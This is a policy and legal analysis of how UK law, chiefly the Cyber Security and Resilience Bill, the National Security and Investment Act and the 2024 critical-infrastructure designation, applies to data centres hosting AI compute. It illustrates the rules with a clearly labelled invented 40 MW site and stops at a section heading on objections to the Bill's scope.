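# UK data centres as critical national infrastructure: state powers to inspect, direct and control ownership of hosted AI compute

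## Hosted AI compute and the laws in question

Data centres are large buildings full of computers that banks, hospitals and government offices depend on. In September 2024 the British government designated them as critical national infrastructure (CNI), its label for facilities and systems whose loss would seriously harm essential services or national security. Some data centres now also hold the specialised chips used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models, so a government with authority over the building has some power over the AI inside it. The extent of that power is harder to determine because the building, the chips and the model often belong to three different companies.

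Two laws matter most. The Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (the Bill), now in its last stages in Parliament, would put larger data centres under a regulator and let ministers give their operators binding instructions. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 (the NSI Act) already lets ministers review the purchase of a company or asset and attach conditions to it, block it or undo it.

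### The layers of a site that hosts AI

"Hosted AI compute" means the AI chips in a data centre and the models that run on them. These depend on the site's land, building, grid connection, back-up generators and cooling equipment. Power and cooling limit how much computing a site can do, so the industry measures sites by electrical power rather than floor area. The relevant measure for the Bill is rated IT load, the maximum power, in megawatts (MW), that a site can supply to computing equipment.

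The chips sit in servers with storage drives and fast networking, so that thousands of them can work on one model. Cloud software runs on top of the hardware, dividing the machines among customers, starting and stopping their jobs, and checking who may log in. The top layer is the model, a set of very large files containing the model weights, which are the numbers learned in training. These files may be both the most valuable thing on the site and the easiest to steal, because anyone who copies them can run the model on suitable chips elsewhere.

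The Office for National Statistics classifies these layers as separate kinds of asset, counting AI models as software, and notes that one business may invest in the building and its cooling while another invests in the servers and software. Who owns what depends on the type of site. In an enterprise data centre, one organisation owns the site and uses it for its own computing. In colocation, a specialist operator provides space, power, cooling and physical security, and its tenants install their own equipment. A global cloud company often owns and runs an entire "hyperscale" campus, though colocation specialists also build capacity for cloud and AI work. Ownership of even a single layer can be complicated. For example, a property company may hold the building, and a leasing company may hold the servers.

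*Mapping the UK's data centres build out*, from the British trade policy research centre CITP, found that British data centres are "almost entirely owned or controlled by a small number of global players". This is hard to check against official statistics. The ONS classifies a business by its main activity, so a property company that owns data centres counts as real estate, and the ONS cannot currently separate out data centre investment or output.

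### How many data centres Britain has

Counts of data centres differ, mainly because the term has no agreed definition, as Shah (2026) points out in *Data centre electricity consumption in Great Britain*. Shah's figures, the energy department's official series, exclude enterprise sites. On that basis, the ONS reports a rise from 221 data centres in 2020 to 239 in 2024. It also cites an estimate by the consultancy Oxford Economics of 266 for 2024, up from 52 in 2000. CITP used an industry database to count 348 live sites at the end of 2025.

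Estimates of total capacity agree more closely. CITP and the House of Commons Library briefing *Data centres* (Hewitt, 2026) both put operational capacity at about 2.0 gigawatts (GW), or 2,000 MW. Across CITP's 348 sites, that averages just under 6 MW each, but the average is misleading because a few large sites hold much of the capacity.

Data centres' electricity consumption is well below their capacity. The sites in the official series drew about 4.5 terawatt-hours from the grid in 2024, roughly 2% of Great Britain's grid electricity and 41% more than in 2020. That is an average of about half a gigawatt, compared with 2.0 GW of capacity. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different sets of sites and different years, but it shows why a threshold based on rated load covers more sites than one based on electricity used.

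The sector is also growing quickly. Hewitt cites a government estimate that the UK will need around 6 GW by 2030. Oxford Economics, cited by the ONS, expects planned developments to add about 6.2 GW by then, though the ONS cautions that not all proposed developments are built.

### An invented site

The following site and companies are invented, and so is the deal, but the arrangement is a plausible one for AI in Britain.

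- A UK colocation company, with a turnover of £500 million, operates a data centre with a rated IT load of 40 MW.
- A US cloud company, with a turnover of £50 billion, leases halls in the building and owns the chips in them.
- A US AI developer, with a turnover of £20 billion, rents those chips and keeps the weights of its model on them.
- A foreign state fund offers to buy 30% of the colocation company.

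The site has a capacity of 40 MW, about seven times the national average and about 2% of the British total. The maximum fines under both laws can rise with a company's turnover.

Suppose an official has authority over the colocation company and nobody else. The company can open the halls and hand over its door logs and its records of each hall's power use. It cannot log in to the servers, because it neither owns nor administers them. It could cut the power to a hall, but this would halt everything the cloud company was running there, including the developer's model, and the official would learn nothing about what the model had been doing. The model's weights would remain on the storage drives, and the developer would normally have copies at other sites, quite possibly in other countries.

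An official with authority over the cloud company can learn and do more, because the company knows which customer rents which machines and can suspend one account without shutting down a whole data hall. Whether the company can read that customer's files depends largely on who holds the encryption keys. To learn what the model can do, how the AI developer trained it and where the other copies are, the official would have to ask the developer, which may have no office in Britain.

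The state fund's offer raises a different problem. A 30% stake in the colocation company would give the fund votes and a share of the profits in the business that runs the building, but no ownership of the chips. The fund might still gain a say in who works at the site, who can enter the data halls and which contractors maintain the cooling. A minister could reasonably worry about that even though the model weights are not for sale.

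### Powers to inspect, to direct and to intervene in ownership

A power to inspect lets a regulator demand documents, enter premises or examine systems. A power to direct lets the government order a company to do something or stop doing it. A power to intervene in ownership lets ministers decide whether a purchase may go ahead, and on what terms.

The Bill's inspection and direction powers apply to organisations that the regulations cover, so their use depends on whether the colocation company, the cloud company or the AI developer counts as one. Under the NSI Act, ministers can intervene only if a transaction is under way or has happened recently, however worried they are about the site.

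The Bill would amend the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 (the NIS Regulations). The minister who opened the Lords debate on the Bill called them "the UK's only cross-sector cyber legislation", according to the official record reproduced by Westminster Brief. They impose security duties on operators of essential services in energy, health, transport, drinking water and digital infrastructure, and on some digital service providers. Twelve regulators share the work across the sectors and the four nations of the UK. Currently, an organisation has to report an incident only once it has caused significant disruption, and the regulations give ministers no emergency power if the intelligence agencies learn of an attack that threatens national security. The Bill would change both. It would also treat data centres above a size threshold as essential services, bring in the larger firms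 that manage other organisations' IT, and allow regulators to designate "critical suppliers", whose failure could seriously disrupt essential or digital services.

The minister told peers that a national security direction might, for example, require a sector to follow new guidance in a crisis, or an organisation to take technical steps to remove an intruder from its network. Both are ordinary cyber defence measures, quite different from an order about an AI model. The Earl of Effingham, replying for the Conservative opposition, complained that artificial intelligence "does not appear to feature in the legislation". A company that hosts or runs AI can still come within the regulations for another reason, such as operating a large data centre.

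The NSI Act has applied since January 2022. According to the UK government, anyone acquiring a business in one of 17 sensitive sectors must notify the Investment Security Unit, the government team that runs the system, before completing a relevant deal. The sectors include AI and data infrastructure. A minister may then "call in" the deal for a full national security assessment, and may make a final order that imposes conditions, blocks the purchase or unwinds it. The power to call in a deal is wider than the duty to notify. Greenberg Traurig's law firm note *UK national security enforcement enters a new phase* reports that the unit has called in deals that fell outside the 17 sectors' rules, including some that nobody had notified, and that ministers can look back five years at such deals. The Act also covers qualifying assets, meaning land, goods, or information of economic value such as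 software. In principle, ministers could review a sale of chips or model weights as well as a sale of shares in the data centre's operator.

Most deals pass through quickly. BCLP's *UK Investment Screening* (2026), another law firm's review, reports that the unit received 1,324 notifications in the year to March 2026. Ministers called in 54 deals and made nine final orders, only one of which blocked a purchase outright. The buyer's nationality does not decide whether the Act applies, and British investors took part in about half of the deals called in.

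### Where the Bill stands

The government introduced the *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) in the House of Commons on 12 November 2025, according to UK Parliament's official progress page. MPs debated its principles at second reading on 6 January 2026, and a committee examined the text in February. The parliamentary session ended before the Commons had finished, so the government carried the Bill over and reintroduced it on 14 May. Report stage, when the whole House can amend a bill, and third reading took place on 16 June.

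The Bill reached the House of Lords the next day. Peers held their second reading on 14 July and began detailed scrutiny in Grand Committee on 1 September. They sent the Bill back with amendments, which the Commons considered on 24 November. Eight days earlier, the Lords' National Resilience Committee had told ministers that the Bill fell short of the security standards the country needs and urged them to widen the scope of cyber regulation, according to *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026).

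As of 6 December 2026, the Bill is not yet law. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) gives 7 December as the date for the Lords to consider the Commons' amendments. Both Houses must agree on the same wording before the Bill can receive royal assent, and they can send it back and forth more than once. Royal assent would not bring every duty into force at once. The minister told peers that the detailed security requirements and the duties of critical suppliers would come later in secondary legislation, which ministers make under powers in an Act.

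### Which ministers hold the powers

Andy Burnham, who became prime minister on 20 July 2026, abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had drawn up the Bill, and divided its work among other departments. The cyber security team went to an enlarged Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, and the team's director still refers to "our" Bill in its September newsletter (DCMS, 2026). According to the UK government's July fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, responsibility for AI strategy passed to the Cabinet Office, as did the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models. The Investment Security Unit moved from the Cabinet Office to the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

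Civil Service World's *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* names the three ministers in charge: Lisa Nandy at Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, Jonathan Reynolds at the business department and Louise Haigh at the Cabinet Office. At the invented site, Nandy's department would therefore be responsible for a direction to the colocation company, and the state fund's offer would go to Reynolds's officials. If the concern were what the AI developer's model could do, the government's own experts would be under Haigh.

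Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons committee on science and technology, warned that the change risked "fragmenting these vital policy areas". MLex's *UK govt details unfinished transfers after scrapping tech ministry* (2026) reported on 10 September that the government had not yet settled where a few functions would go, and that the business department was keeping AI growth, innovation and infrastructure even though the Cabinet Office was responsible for overall AI strategy.

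Moving a team between departments affects staffing more than legal powers. Both laws give powers to "the Secretary of State", which in British statutes means any of the senior ministers who hold that title, so a move neither creates nor removes a power. The Privy Council (2026) record of Nandy's appointment also lists the old science and technology post in brackets after the new title, which suggests that any function the law assigns to that post by name has passed to Nandy. Coordination is more likely to be a problem. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, holds a joint post in the Cabinet Office and the business department, according to Government Technology's *No Tech Minister in Burnham's new government*, but has no post in the department taking the Bill through Parliament.

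## What the September 2024 designation changed

The September 2024 designation gave ministers no legal power over data centres. Critical national infrastructure is an administrative category. A government department decides what belongs in it, and the decision mainly affects how officials treat the companies concerned.

### How Britain designates CNI

The National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), which advises on physical and personnel security, gives the official definition of critical national infrastructure (CNI) on its *Contact Us* web page. CNI means the critical elements of infrastructure, including facilities, systems, networks and the essential workers who run them, whose loss or compromise could have either of two effects. The first is a "major detrimental impact on the availability, integrity or delivery of essential services", including services whose failure could cause many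 deaths, taking into account significant economic or social effects. The second is a "significant impact on national security, national defence, or the functioning of the state".

Each sector has a lead government department, which identifies and classifies the CNI within it. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security, sets out the method in a 2023 flyer, *Improving our understanding of Critical National Infrastructure*. Officials list a sector's essential functions, find the systems that provide them, and assess how each system's failure would affect the sector. They then map the supporting systems and the organisations that run them, and assess the effects on other sectors. The results go into a database that only security-cleared officials can open, so the public cannot look up which sites are on it.

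Designating a whole sector is less precise than designating individual sites. Before 2024 the government had designated some data centres that hosted sensitive data, case by case, according to the August 2025 edition of the Commons Library briefing on data centres. In September 2024 it designated data infrastructure as a whole, without setting a minimum size. The definition of critical national infrastructure still covers only "critical elements", and a small site whose failure would harm only its owner would be unlikely to meet it. The hypothetical 40 MW site is a stronger candidate, though much would depend on whose services run there.

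Official documents classify data centres differently. The ministerial statement in UK Parliament's *Designation of UK Data Infrastructure as Critical National Infrastructure* (2024) makes data infrastructure a sub-sector of communications, while NPSA lists data centres as a separate sector. NPSA also gives the total number of sectors as 13 but lists 14. Legal duties do not depend on the category, so the discrepancy matters less than it otherwise would.

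### Whether the label carries legal force

The ministerial statement cites no Act of Parliament. It places data infrastructure under existing CNI structures led by the Cabinet Office and describes the benefit as improved government "visibility and engagement" with the industry. The Commons Library briefing says designation does not, in itself, introduce any new requirements on data centres. On the day of the designation, sector representatives told The Record, a cyber security news site, that the government's promise of safer data was more a statement of intent than an immediate result.

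Later government documents confirm this. In a March 2026 policy paper on data centres, eighteen months after the designation, the government argued for the Bill on the grounds that there were "currently no minimum requirements for cyber security or operational resilience". Two months earlier, an MP had asked what protections and ownership safeguards the government planned for large AI and data centre sites. In reply, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Centres*, listed the designation, the Bill and the NSI Act separately. He described the Bill as a way to introduce regulatory oversight, and the only existing powers he mentioned were those in the NSI Act.

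The CNI label can have legal consequences where a law attaches them. Under the *Space Industry Regulations 2021*, once a minister determines that a space site is CNI, the licence holder must take appropriate and proportionate security measures and cooperate with the government's protective security advisers. The 2024 designation of data centres triggered no comparable duties. Some cloud companies already had security duties under the NIS Regulations, but these applied to them as digital service providers, regardless of the designation.

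### From consultation to announcement

The previous, Conservative government had been considering stronger measures. In July 2022 it asked for views on protecting data infrastructure from unwanted access and from disruption such as extreme weather. That month a heatwave knocked out two data centres serving an NHS trust. The failures took down most clinical IT systems at three hospitals, and the trust spent an unplanned £1.4 million on technology.

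In December 2023, the UK government's consultation *Protecting and enhancing the security and resilience of UK data infrastructure* proposed a regulator for data centres. It warned that the amount and value of the data in data centres made them attractive targets. Colocation companies and similar providers would have had to register, take proportionate security measures and report incidents, and the regulator could have required tests. Officials argued that commercial motives alone would not produce enough security, because a serious failure could do far more damage to the country than to the operator.

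The trade body techUK disagreed, telling the government in March 2024 that the sector was "adequately addressing risks" through existing regulation and the performance terms in customer contracts. That is harder to accept given techUK's own report on climate risks that November, in which it acknowledged that companies varied widely in how they adopted the relevant standards, and that for some the process looked like "a routine formality".

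Labour won the election in July 2024 and inherited the proposals. The Commons Library notes that by August 2025 the government had still not published a response to the consultation. It had, however, classed data centres as CNI, which Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced on 12 September 2024. This was the first CNI designation since space and defence in 2015. In the government's announcement, *Data centres to be given massive boost and protections from cyber criminals*, Kyle called data centres "the engines of modern life" and said the status would improve cooperation with the government against cyber criminals and unexpected events.

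The accompanying statement to Parliament justified the designation on the grounds that essential services depend on data centres, that the data inside them attracts cyber and physical attacks, and that floods and heatwaves can disrupt them. It also said that technologies such as AI would need more data centre and cloud capacity. Kyle cited that summer's CrowdStrike incident, which affected 60% of GP practices, as an example. The incident is a poor example because its cause was a faulty update to security software, which better protection for data centres would not have prevented.

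The government promised a dedicated team of senior officials to monitor and anticipate threats, give companies priority access to the NCSC and other security agencies, and coordinate access to the emergency services during an incident. The government said that if attackers hit a data centre holding critical NHS records, it would step in to make sure contingency plans were in place, but it did not say what power it would use.

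The designation was a step towards regulation. In April 2025 ministers proposed bringing data infrastructure under the cyber security regulations, "recognising their new status", in a statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025). The Bill includes this proposal and would impose the duties that the designation did not.

### Advice, crisis support and electricity

Before the designation, NPSA and the NCSC had published joint security guidance for data centre customers in February 2023, including questions to ask an operator about matters such as backup power. The designation added priority and a team for companies to call, both useful in an emergency. This help gives officials no right to enter a data hall, and companies can ignore the advice.

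The most concrete benefit is protection from power cuts. If demand for electricity threatens to exceed supply, grid operators can cut off areas in turn under an emergency plan. CNI sites are exempt, according to the Commons Library. Data centres have back-up generators, but these need fuel, so the exemption would be useful in a long shortage.

The government also claimed that CNI status would deter cyber criminals from attacking data centres. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, cited in the Commons Library briefing, described as "somewhat optimistic" the claim that designation would protect data centres from cyber attacks, given that designation came with no new requirements. A change in classification alone seems unlikely to deter attackers.

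### Planning permission

If the security effects were modest, perhaps the main beneficiaries were companies that wanted to build data centres. The announcement offers some support for this view. In it, the government said the new status would reassure businesses setting up in the UK. It also welcomed a £3.75 billion data centre proposed for Hertfordshire by the developer DC01UK, which had just submitted plans to the local council. Kyle called the investment "a vote of confidence".

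Dame Dawn Childs, chief executive of the developer Pure DC, hoped the designation would bring people together and make new projects easier, according to City AM's *UK government says data centres are now Critical National Infrastructure*. In *The era of cat videos has ended*, the operator Kao Data welcomed the attention that designation would bring from local authorities and hoped that a national policy on where to build would follow. In November 2025 the minister presenting new planning rules to the Lords cited the designation as a sign of how much the economy depends on data centres, as recorded in Westminster Brief's *Infrastructure Planning (Business or Commercial Projects) (Amendment) Regulations*.

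The government says that the designation was about security and resilience, and that ministers changed planning policy separately and openly. The dates support this, since ministers began consulting on planning policy for data centres on 30 July 2024, six weeks before the designation. Pennycook (2025), in *National Infrastructure Planning*, presented the later policy changes as a result of that consultation, which was about economic growth.

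A developer can cite CNI status in support of a planning application, but planning policy sets how councils must weigh the need for data centres. In October 2023 the then government refused permission for a 147 MW data centre near Slough because it would harm the green belt. The local council had argued that, with no national policy on where data centres should go, it could not accept that this one had to be there. In December 2024 ministers revised the National Planning Policy Framework, which guides councils in England, to tell them to identify suitable locations for data centres. After further updates, councils must now give "substantial weight" to the national need for data centres, according to the November 2026 edition of the Commons Library briefing.

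Developers can also ask to use the regime for nationally significant infrastructure, in which a minister decides instead of the council. Travers Smith's *Planning Data Centres in the UK*, a law firm's guide, gives about six months for the examination and up to three more for the decision. The full process has often taken much longer, averaging 4.2 years for projects of all kinds that obtained consent in 2021. Pennycook told Parliament on 23 March 2026 that no data centre had yet received consent by this route.

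The designation therefore probably helped developers by strengthening their case for planning permission, but planning policy helped them more. Neither gave the government more control over what happens inside a data centre after it opens.

### The Data Centre Covenant

By autumn 2026 local opposition to new data centres was growing, and the government tried to attach some obligations to its support. On 28 October, alongside Chancellor John Healey's Budget, HM Treasury published *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026). Woollacott's *Data Centre Covenant* (2026) quotes the government describing it as "a clear offer" of faster and more certain delivery in return for responsible development.

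The Covenant sets tests on energy costs, local investment, the environment, jobs and security. Bot Mutiny's *UK Data Centre Covenant Sets Five Tests for Data Centres* (2026), a blog's summary of the text, lists four security commitments. Data centres should:

- provide the NHS and other public services with secure and reliable access to computing power
- work with the NCSC and the other national technical authorities
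- share relevant information with the government
- take part in government exercises on prioritising essential services

These commitments go further than the 2024 designation, especially the first. The Treasury wants more options if computing power becomes scarce worldwide, and the exercises would presumably help officials plan who gets it.

The tests do not bind anyone by themselves. The Treasury "encouraged" all data centres to meet them, but only "strategic" ones must, as a condition of extra government help. It has not yet defined "strategic". Bot Mutiny found no penalty or enforcement mechanism for missing a test.

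The offer of help with power could still be a strong incentive for companies to accept government conditions. The government would reserve grid connections for strategic sites or give them connections freed up by projects that leave the queue, and "exceptionally strategic" sites could generate their own power while they wait. According to techUK, one developer's connection date slipped to 2038, and a company facing such a delay might agree to a great deal in return for help. Once a site is connected, the government has much less leverage unless the company's commitments are in a contract or some other binding form.

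### What the label changes at the invented site

If an intruder gets into the cooling controls at the 40 MW site, the colocation company can call the government's data infrastructure team and expect priority help from the NCSC, but the designation doesn't require it to report the intrusion. The company can also refuse if officials ask for a list of tenants or a tour of the halls, because the designation gives officials no power to compel it to provide either.

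The designation also covers the US cloud company. The government said in 2024 that CNI would include cloud operators as well as the buildings, and named Microsoft, Amazon and Google as examples. It did not mention AI developers or model weights. The developer benefits if the building is better protected and keeps its power in a shortage, but the designation gives officials no access to the developer's model and no say over its use.

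The Covenant adds little here. The site is already running, so faster grid access matters only if the colocation company wants to expand. The colocation company also could not promise computing power to the NHS, because the cloud company owns the chips and the AI developer is renting them.

The state fund can offer to buy 30% of the colocation company, just as it could before the designation. CNI status may make a minister more worried about the sale, but any power to stop it comes from the NSI Act.

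## Which data centres and companies the Bill regulates

The Bill would impose duties, which the 2024 designation did not, but only on companies that fit one of its legal categories. The main categories do not mention AI chips or models. A company that hosts or runs AI would come under the regulations if it operates a large enough data centre, sells cloud computing or manages other organisations' IT. A regulator could also designate it as a critical supplier.

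### What counts as a data centre

Clause 4 of the Bill, in the version UK Parliament published in November 2025, adds data infrastructure to the sectors the NIS Regulations cover. It defines a data centre as a physical structure that contains an area for housing, connecting and operating IT equipment. The structure must also provide at least one kind of supporting infrastructure: electricity supply, environmental control such as cooling, security, or systems that keep the site running when something fails. A "data centre service" is the provision of such a structure.

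The essential service is therefore the building and its supporting systems, rather than the computing inside. According to the government's March 2026 policy paper on data centres, operators must manage risks to the systems "on which their essential service relies". For a colocation company, those would include the cooling controls and door locks, but not normally its tenants' servers.

A structure can be a whole building, part of one or a group of buildings. A company would therefore struggle to avoid regulation by dividing a campus into small blocks, but the clause does not specify how close together buildings must be to form a group. A company with thirty separate 0.9 MW sites around the country, totalling 27 MW, might still have no data centre large enough to be regulated.

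### The 1 MW and 10 MW thresholds

The Bill's threshold for regulation is a rated IT load of 1 MW for most data centres and 10 MW for enterprise data centres. An enterprise data centre is one that a company owns or manages in connection with its own business, and whose sole purpose is to provide IT services for that business.

The March policy paper gives the same figures. According to UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), the figures were still in the Bill in late August, when Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, proposed adding a risk-based test.

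A threshold of 1 MW is low for an industry whose sites average just under 6 MW. The policy paper reports that ten operators earn 80% of the industry's revenue and control two-thirds of its live capacity, which would be about 1.3 GW of the national total of 2.0 GW. A regulator could therefore oversee most of the country's capacity by dealing with ten companies.

The Bill is less clear about how to measure a half-empty site. It defines rated IT load as the maximum power available for the IT equipment "housed in the data centre", while the policy paper refers to the power supplied to installed equipment in normal operation. If a company builds a 12 MW enterprise site and fills half of it with chips, the natural reading of the Bill gives 12 MW, above the threshold, while the policy paper's description gives about 6 MW, below it. The Bill's wording would prevail, but the company could argue from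 the word "housed" that only the equipment already there counts. Companies often install AI chips in stages, so the interpretation could determine when their duties begin.

### Smaller sites and government sites

An operator that meets the threshold becomes an operator of essential services without any decision by a regulator. The existing NIS Regulations also let a regulator designate a company below the threshold if an incident there would be likely to disrupt the essential service significantly. Clause 13 of the Bill refers to data centre operators designated in this way, so the power would extend to small data centres.

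The minister Kanishka Narayan told the Commons committee in February that capacity was a proxy for how essential a data centre is, but that the critical supplier rules would cover smaller sites "in part" if they were highly critical and supplied essential services (Parallel Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate*, 2026).

Kidron's amendment would have brought a data centre of any size under the Bill if Ofcom, the communications regulator, thought an incident there was likely to have a significant impact on the economy or daily life. Ofcom would have had to consider in particular the site's customers and its links to essential services. The existing power to designate smaller operators already seems to achieve much of this, if the regulator is willing to use it.

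Clause 5 applies the rules to data centres run by or on behalf of the Crown (in practice, central government). The intelligence agencies MI5, MI6 and GCHQ are exempt. A commercial company's service to the government is also exempt "to the extent" that it exists to handle secret or top secret material. At a shared site, the operator would still have duties for the halls not used for that service.

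The policy paper describes this exemption more broadly, as covering services that handle such material on behalf of the government. Under the Bill's wording, a department that ran its own top secret data centre without a commercial provider would apparently have to comply, unless it was one of the three agencies.

### Cloud companies and firms that manage IT

The NIS Regulations already cover cloud companies as "relevant digital service providers", along with online marketplaces and search engines. The Bill's new definition of cloud computing covers remote, on-demand, self-service access to a pool of shareable computing resources, such as servers, storage or software. The pool must be "scalable and elastic", meaning the amount in use can rise or fall automatically with demand. A company's private cloud, used only for its own business, does not count.

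The Bill also changes what these companies must protect. Their present duty to prevent and limit incidents is meant to keep the service running. Clause 8 replaces that aim with the security of the systems, which the minister told the Commons committee includes the confidentiality of data, according to Parallel Parliament. This matters for hosted AI because a thief can copy model weights without interrupting the service.

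The Bill would bring managed service providers under the regulations for the first time. Clause 9 defines them as firms contracted to manage a customer's IT systems on an ongoing basis, for example through support, monitoring or administration. The firm must also gain access to the customer's systems, remotely or on site. Westminster Brief reports that the minister who opened the Lords debate said such firms' "deep access" to their customers' systems makes them attractive to attackers.

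Providing a data centre service does not make a colocation company a managed service provider, but other services it sells might. Many colocation companies offer "remote hands", in which their technicians restart or repair a tenant's equipment. Replacing a failed drive on request is hardly ongoing management, but a contract to monitor and maintain the tenant's servers looks much more like ongoing management and could also bring the company under the duties of managed service providers.

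The Bill exempts small companies from regulation as cloud or managed service providers. It uses the EU definition, under which a small company has fewer than 50 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. Bodies controlled by public authorities are also exempt unless they earn more than half their income commercially.

### Critical suppliers

A regulator can designate a company as a critical supplier under clause 12 if all of the following are true:

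- The company supplies goods or services directly to an operator of essential services, a digital service provider or a managed service provider.
- It relies on network and information systems to do so.
- An incident affecting those systems could disrupt essential, digital or managed services.
- The disruption would probably have significant effects on the economy or on everyday life in at least part of the UK.

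When deciding whether to designate a supplier, the regulator must consider whether the customer could get the same thing elsewhere, and how severe, widespread and long any disruption would be. It must also consider whether the customer's own duties, or another regulator's oversight of the supplier, would deal with the risk well enough, which makes designation a fallback for risks that other rules don't cover.

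Before designating a company, the regulator must consult other regulators with a relevant connection to it. It must also give the company written reasons and a reasonable period to respond, and take account of the response. If it goes ahead, it issues a second notice with its reasons and the start date. A designated company that reasonably believes it no longer meets the test must tell the regulator and provide evidence, and the regulator may then revoke the designation.

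The requirement for direct supply leaves out indirect suppliers. At the invented site, the contractor that maintains the cooling controls supplies the colocation company directly, so a regulator could consider designating it. If that contractor depended entirely on another firm's software, the regulator could not designate the software firm unless that firm also had a direct contract with a regulated company. Lord Arbuthnot and Lord Clement-Jones proposed covering supply "through one or more intermediaries", according to UK Parliament's *Amendments to Be Moved in Grand Committee*.

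Lord Ravensdale's amendment would have narrowed the test for designating suppliers. Regulators could not have designated a supplier solely because it served a single essential service operator, and would have had to assess whether the supplier's failure posed a systemic risk. This would have reduced the number of designations, but it could have excluded the only supplier of a part that one very important hospital or power company needs.

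A regulator cannot designate a company as a critical supplier for a service that already makes the company a digital service provider. This rules out designating a large cloud company for its ordinary cloud business, even if many hospitals depend on it, but the regulator can designate a small cloud company because its size exempts it from the rules for digital service providers.

### Which regulator is responsible

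Clause 4 makes the Secretary of State and Ofcom, "acting jointly", the regulator for data centres. The policy paper describes Ofcom as the "operational regulator", which would check compliance and could inspect sites and impose fines. The clause itself does not divide the work this way, and it leaves unclear whether Ofcom could take a major decision, such as designating a site below the threshold, without the Secretary of State's agreement.

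Clause 4 of the Bill as introduced names the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, whose functions have probably passed to Nandy. Responsibility for the Bill extends beyond one department. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, who tabled the government's amendments in the Lords, holds posts in the business department and at least one other, according to Hansard's *Digital Government (Disclosure of Information) Regulations 2026* (2026).

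The data protection regulator, which the Bill calls the Information Commission, regulates cloud companies and managed service providers. It must send GCHQ a copy of its register of digital service providers every year. Whichever regulator designates a critical supplier also oversees it. For example, an energy regulator could designate a supplier to power companies, and the Information Commission could designate a supplier to cloud companies.

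Several regulators may designate the same supplier, and must then coordinate their work unless the burden of doing so would outweigh the benefits. A supplier with customers in many sectors could still have to deal with several regulators at once.

Across all the sectors, Part 3 of the Bill lets ministers set strategic priorities for the regulators, make detailed rules and issue a code of practice. They could also extend regulation to other activities that met the Bill's test of being essential.

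### Companies based abroad

All four routes apply whether or not a company has an establishment in the UK. A foreign company that operates a data centre in the UK must register with the regulator. Under clause 13, which extends an existing duty to data centres, it must also nominate someone in the UK to act on its behalf. A cloud company with its principal office abroad must, within three months, register and appoint a UK representative whom the Information Commission or GCHQ can contact.

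Managed service providers must also register, giving their names, addresses, directors and contact details. A critical supplier can be a foreign company whose deliveries take place outside the UK. The designation provisions do not themselves require such a supplier to appoint a representative, so a regulator might find it harder to serve documents on it.

The Bill covers cloud companies and managed service providers only if they provide their service "in the United Kingdom". A company that rents cloud storage to a British hospital clearly does. The hypothetical site is harder to classify because a US cloud company rents chips in Britain to a US developer, and the definition does not specify whether the location of the machines or the customer matters. The cloud company would almost certainly have British customers too, which would make it a digital service provider, but it is unclear whether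 its duties would cover the machines that the developer uses.

### How the invented site and three others would fare

The table shows the most likely position of the three companies at the invented 40 MW site, and then three further examples. In both private clusters, an AI developer owns the building and uses it only for its own research and training.

| Company or site | Likely position | Regulator |
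|---|---|---|
| Colocation company at the 40 MW site | Operator of essential services | Secretary of State and Ofcom |
| Cloud company renting out chips there | Digital service provider | Information Commission |
| AI developer renting those chips | Outside, unless its own service counts as cloud computing or search | None, or the Information Commission |
| AI developer's private 12 MW cluster | Operator of essential services | Secretary of State and Ofcom |
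| AI developer's private 8 MW cluster | Outside, unless a regulator designates it | None |
| Cloud company selling capacity from its own large building | Both operator of essential services and digital service provider | Secretary of State and Ofcom, and the Information Commission |

The Bill clearly covers the colocation company, whose building has 40 times the required capacity. The cloud company is clearly a digital service provider, but this contract may not be for cloud computing. If the AI developer has reserved a fixed block of chips for three years, the block need not grow or shrink with demand, and the developer may not be sharing it with anyone. The cloud company could then argue that its duties don't apply to the block. If its staff also administered the developer's systems, the arrangement might be a managed service instead.

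Part of a building can be a data centre, so if the cloud company installs its own security or back-up power in a hall it leases, it might be providing a data centre service there as well. The colocation company would then be responsible for the building and the cloud company for the hall inside it. Ofcom could settle this in guidance, preferably before an incident leads the two companies to dispute who is responsible.

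The AI developer is harder to classify. It is a customer at this site, and renting chips brings no duties. But it may also sell access to its model over the internet. That would give its own customers software and computing power on demand, which resembles the definition of cloud computing. A chatbot that searches the web and returns links might also count as a search engine. According to UK Parliament's list, Kidron and Clement-Jones tabled an amendment to establish whether the definition of digital services includes generative AI models. If the definition does include them, the developer would have to register and appoint a UK representative, even if it had no office in the UK.

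The developer could also become a critical supplier. If a power company bought the model directly and relied on it to run the grid, the energy regulator could consider designating the developer. If the power company bought access through the cloud company, the developer would be supplying a digital service provider, and the Information Commission would decide whether to designate it. Either regulator would have to show that an incident could cause serious disruption, which would rule out a model that staff use to draft emails.

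Whether the Bill regulates the private clusters can depend on whether they count as "enterprise" data centres. A 12 MW cluster is above both thresholds, so its classification makes no difference. An 8 MW cluster is exempt only if its sole purpose is to provide IT services for the developer's business. If the developer finishes training a model and starts using the cluster to answer paying customers' questions, it could argue that the cluster still meets this test because serving customers is its business. A regulator could reply that the customers are now receiving the IT service, so the 1 MW threshold applies and the site is regulated. The policy paper supports the regulator, describing enterprise sites as those that serve only the owner's own IT needs, but the Bill's wording allows either reading.

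Corporate groups could face a similar problem, because many hold property in one subsidiary and run their business through another. Under the definition, the site must serve the business of the same person who owns or manages it, and there is no provision for groups. An 8 MW cluster might therefore lose enterprise status because of which subsidiary holds the lease.

A cloud company that runs its own data centre would probably have two sets of duties, one as a data centre operator and one as a cloud provider. The Bill excludes data centre services from managed services, and managed services from cloud computing, but it does not exclude data centre services from cloud computing. The company could argue that it sells computing and does not provide a data centre to anyone, but that argument is weak because the enterprise category would make little sense if a company had to provide the data centre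 to somebody else. A single break-in could therefore concern both Ofcom and the Information Commission.

### Objections to the scope

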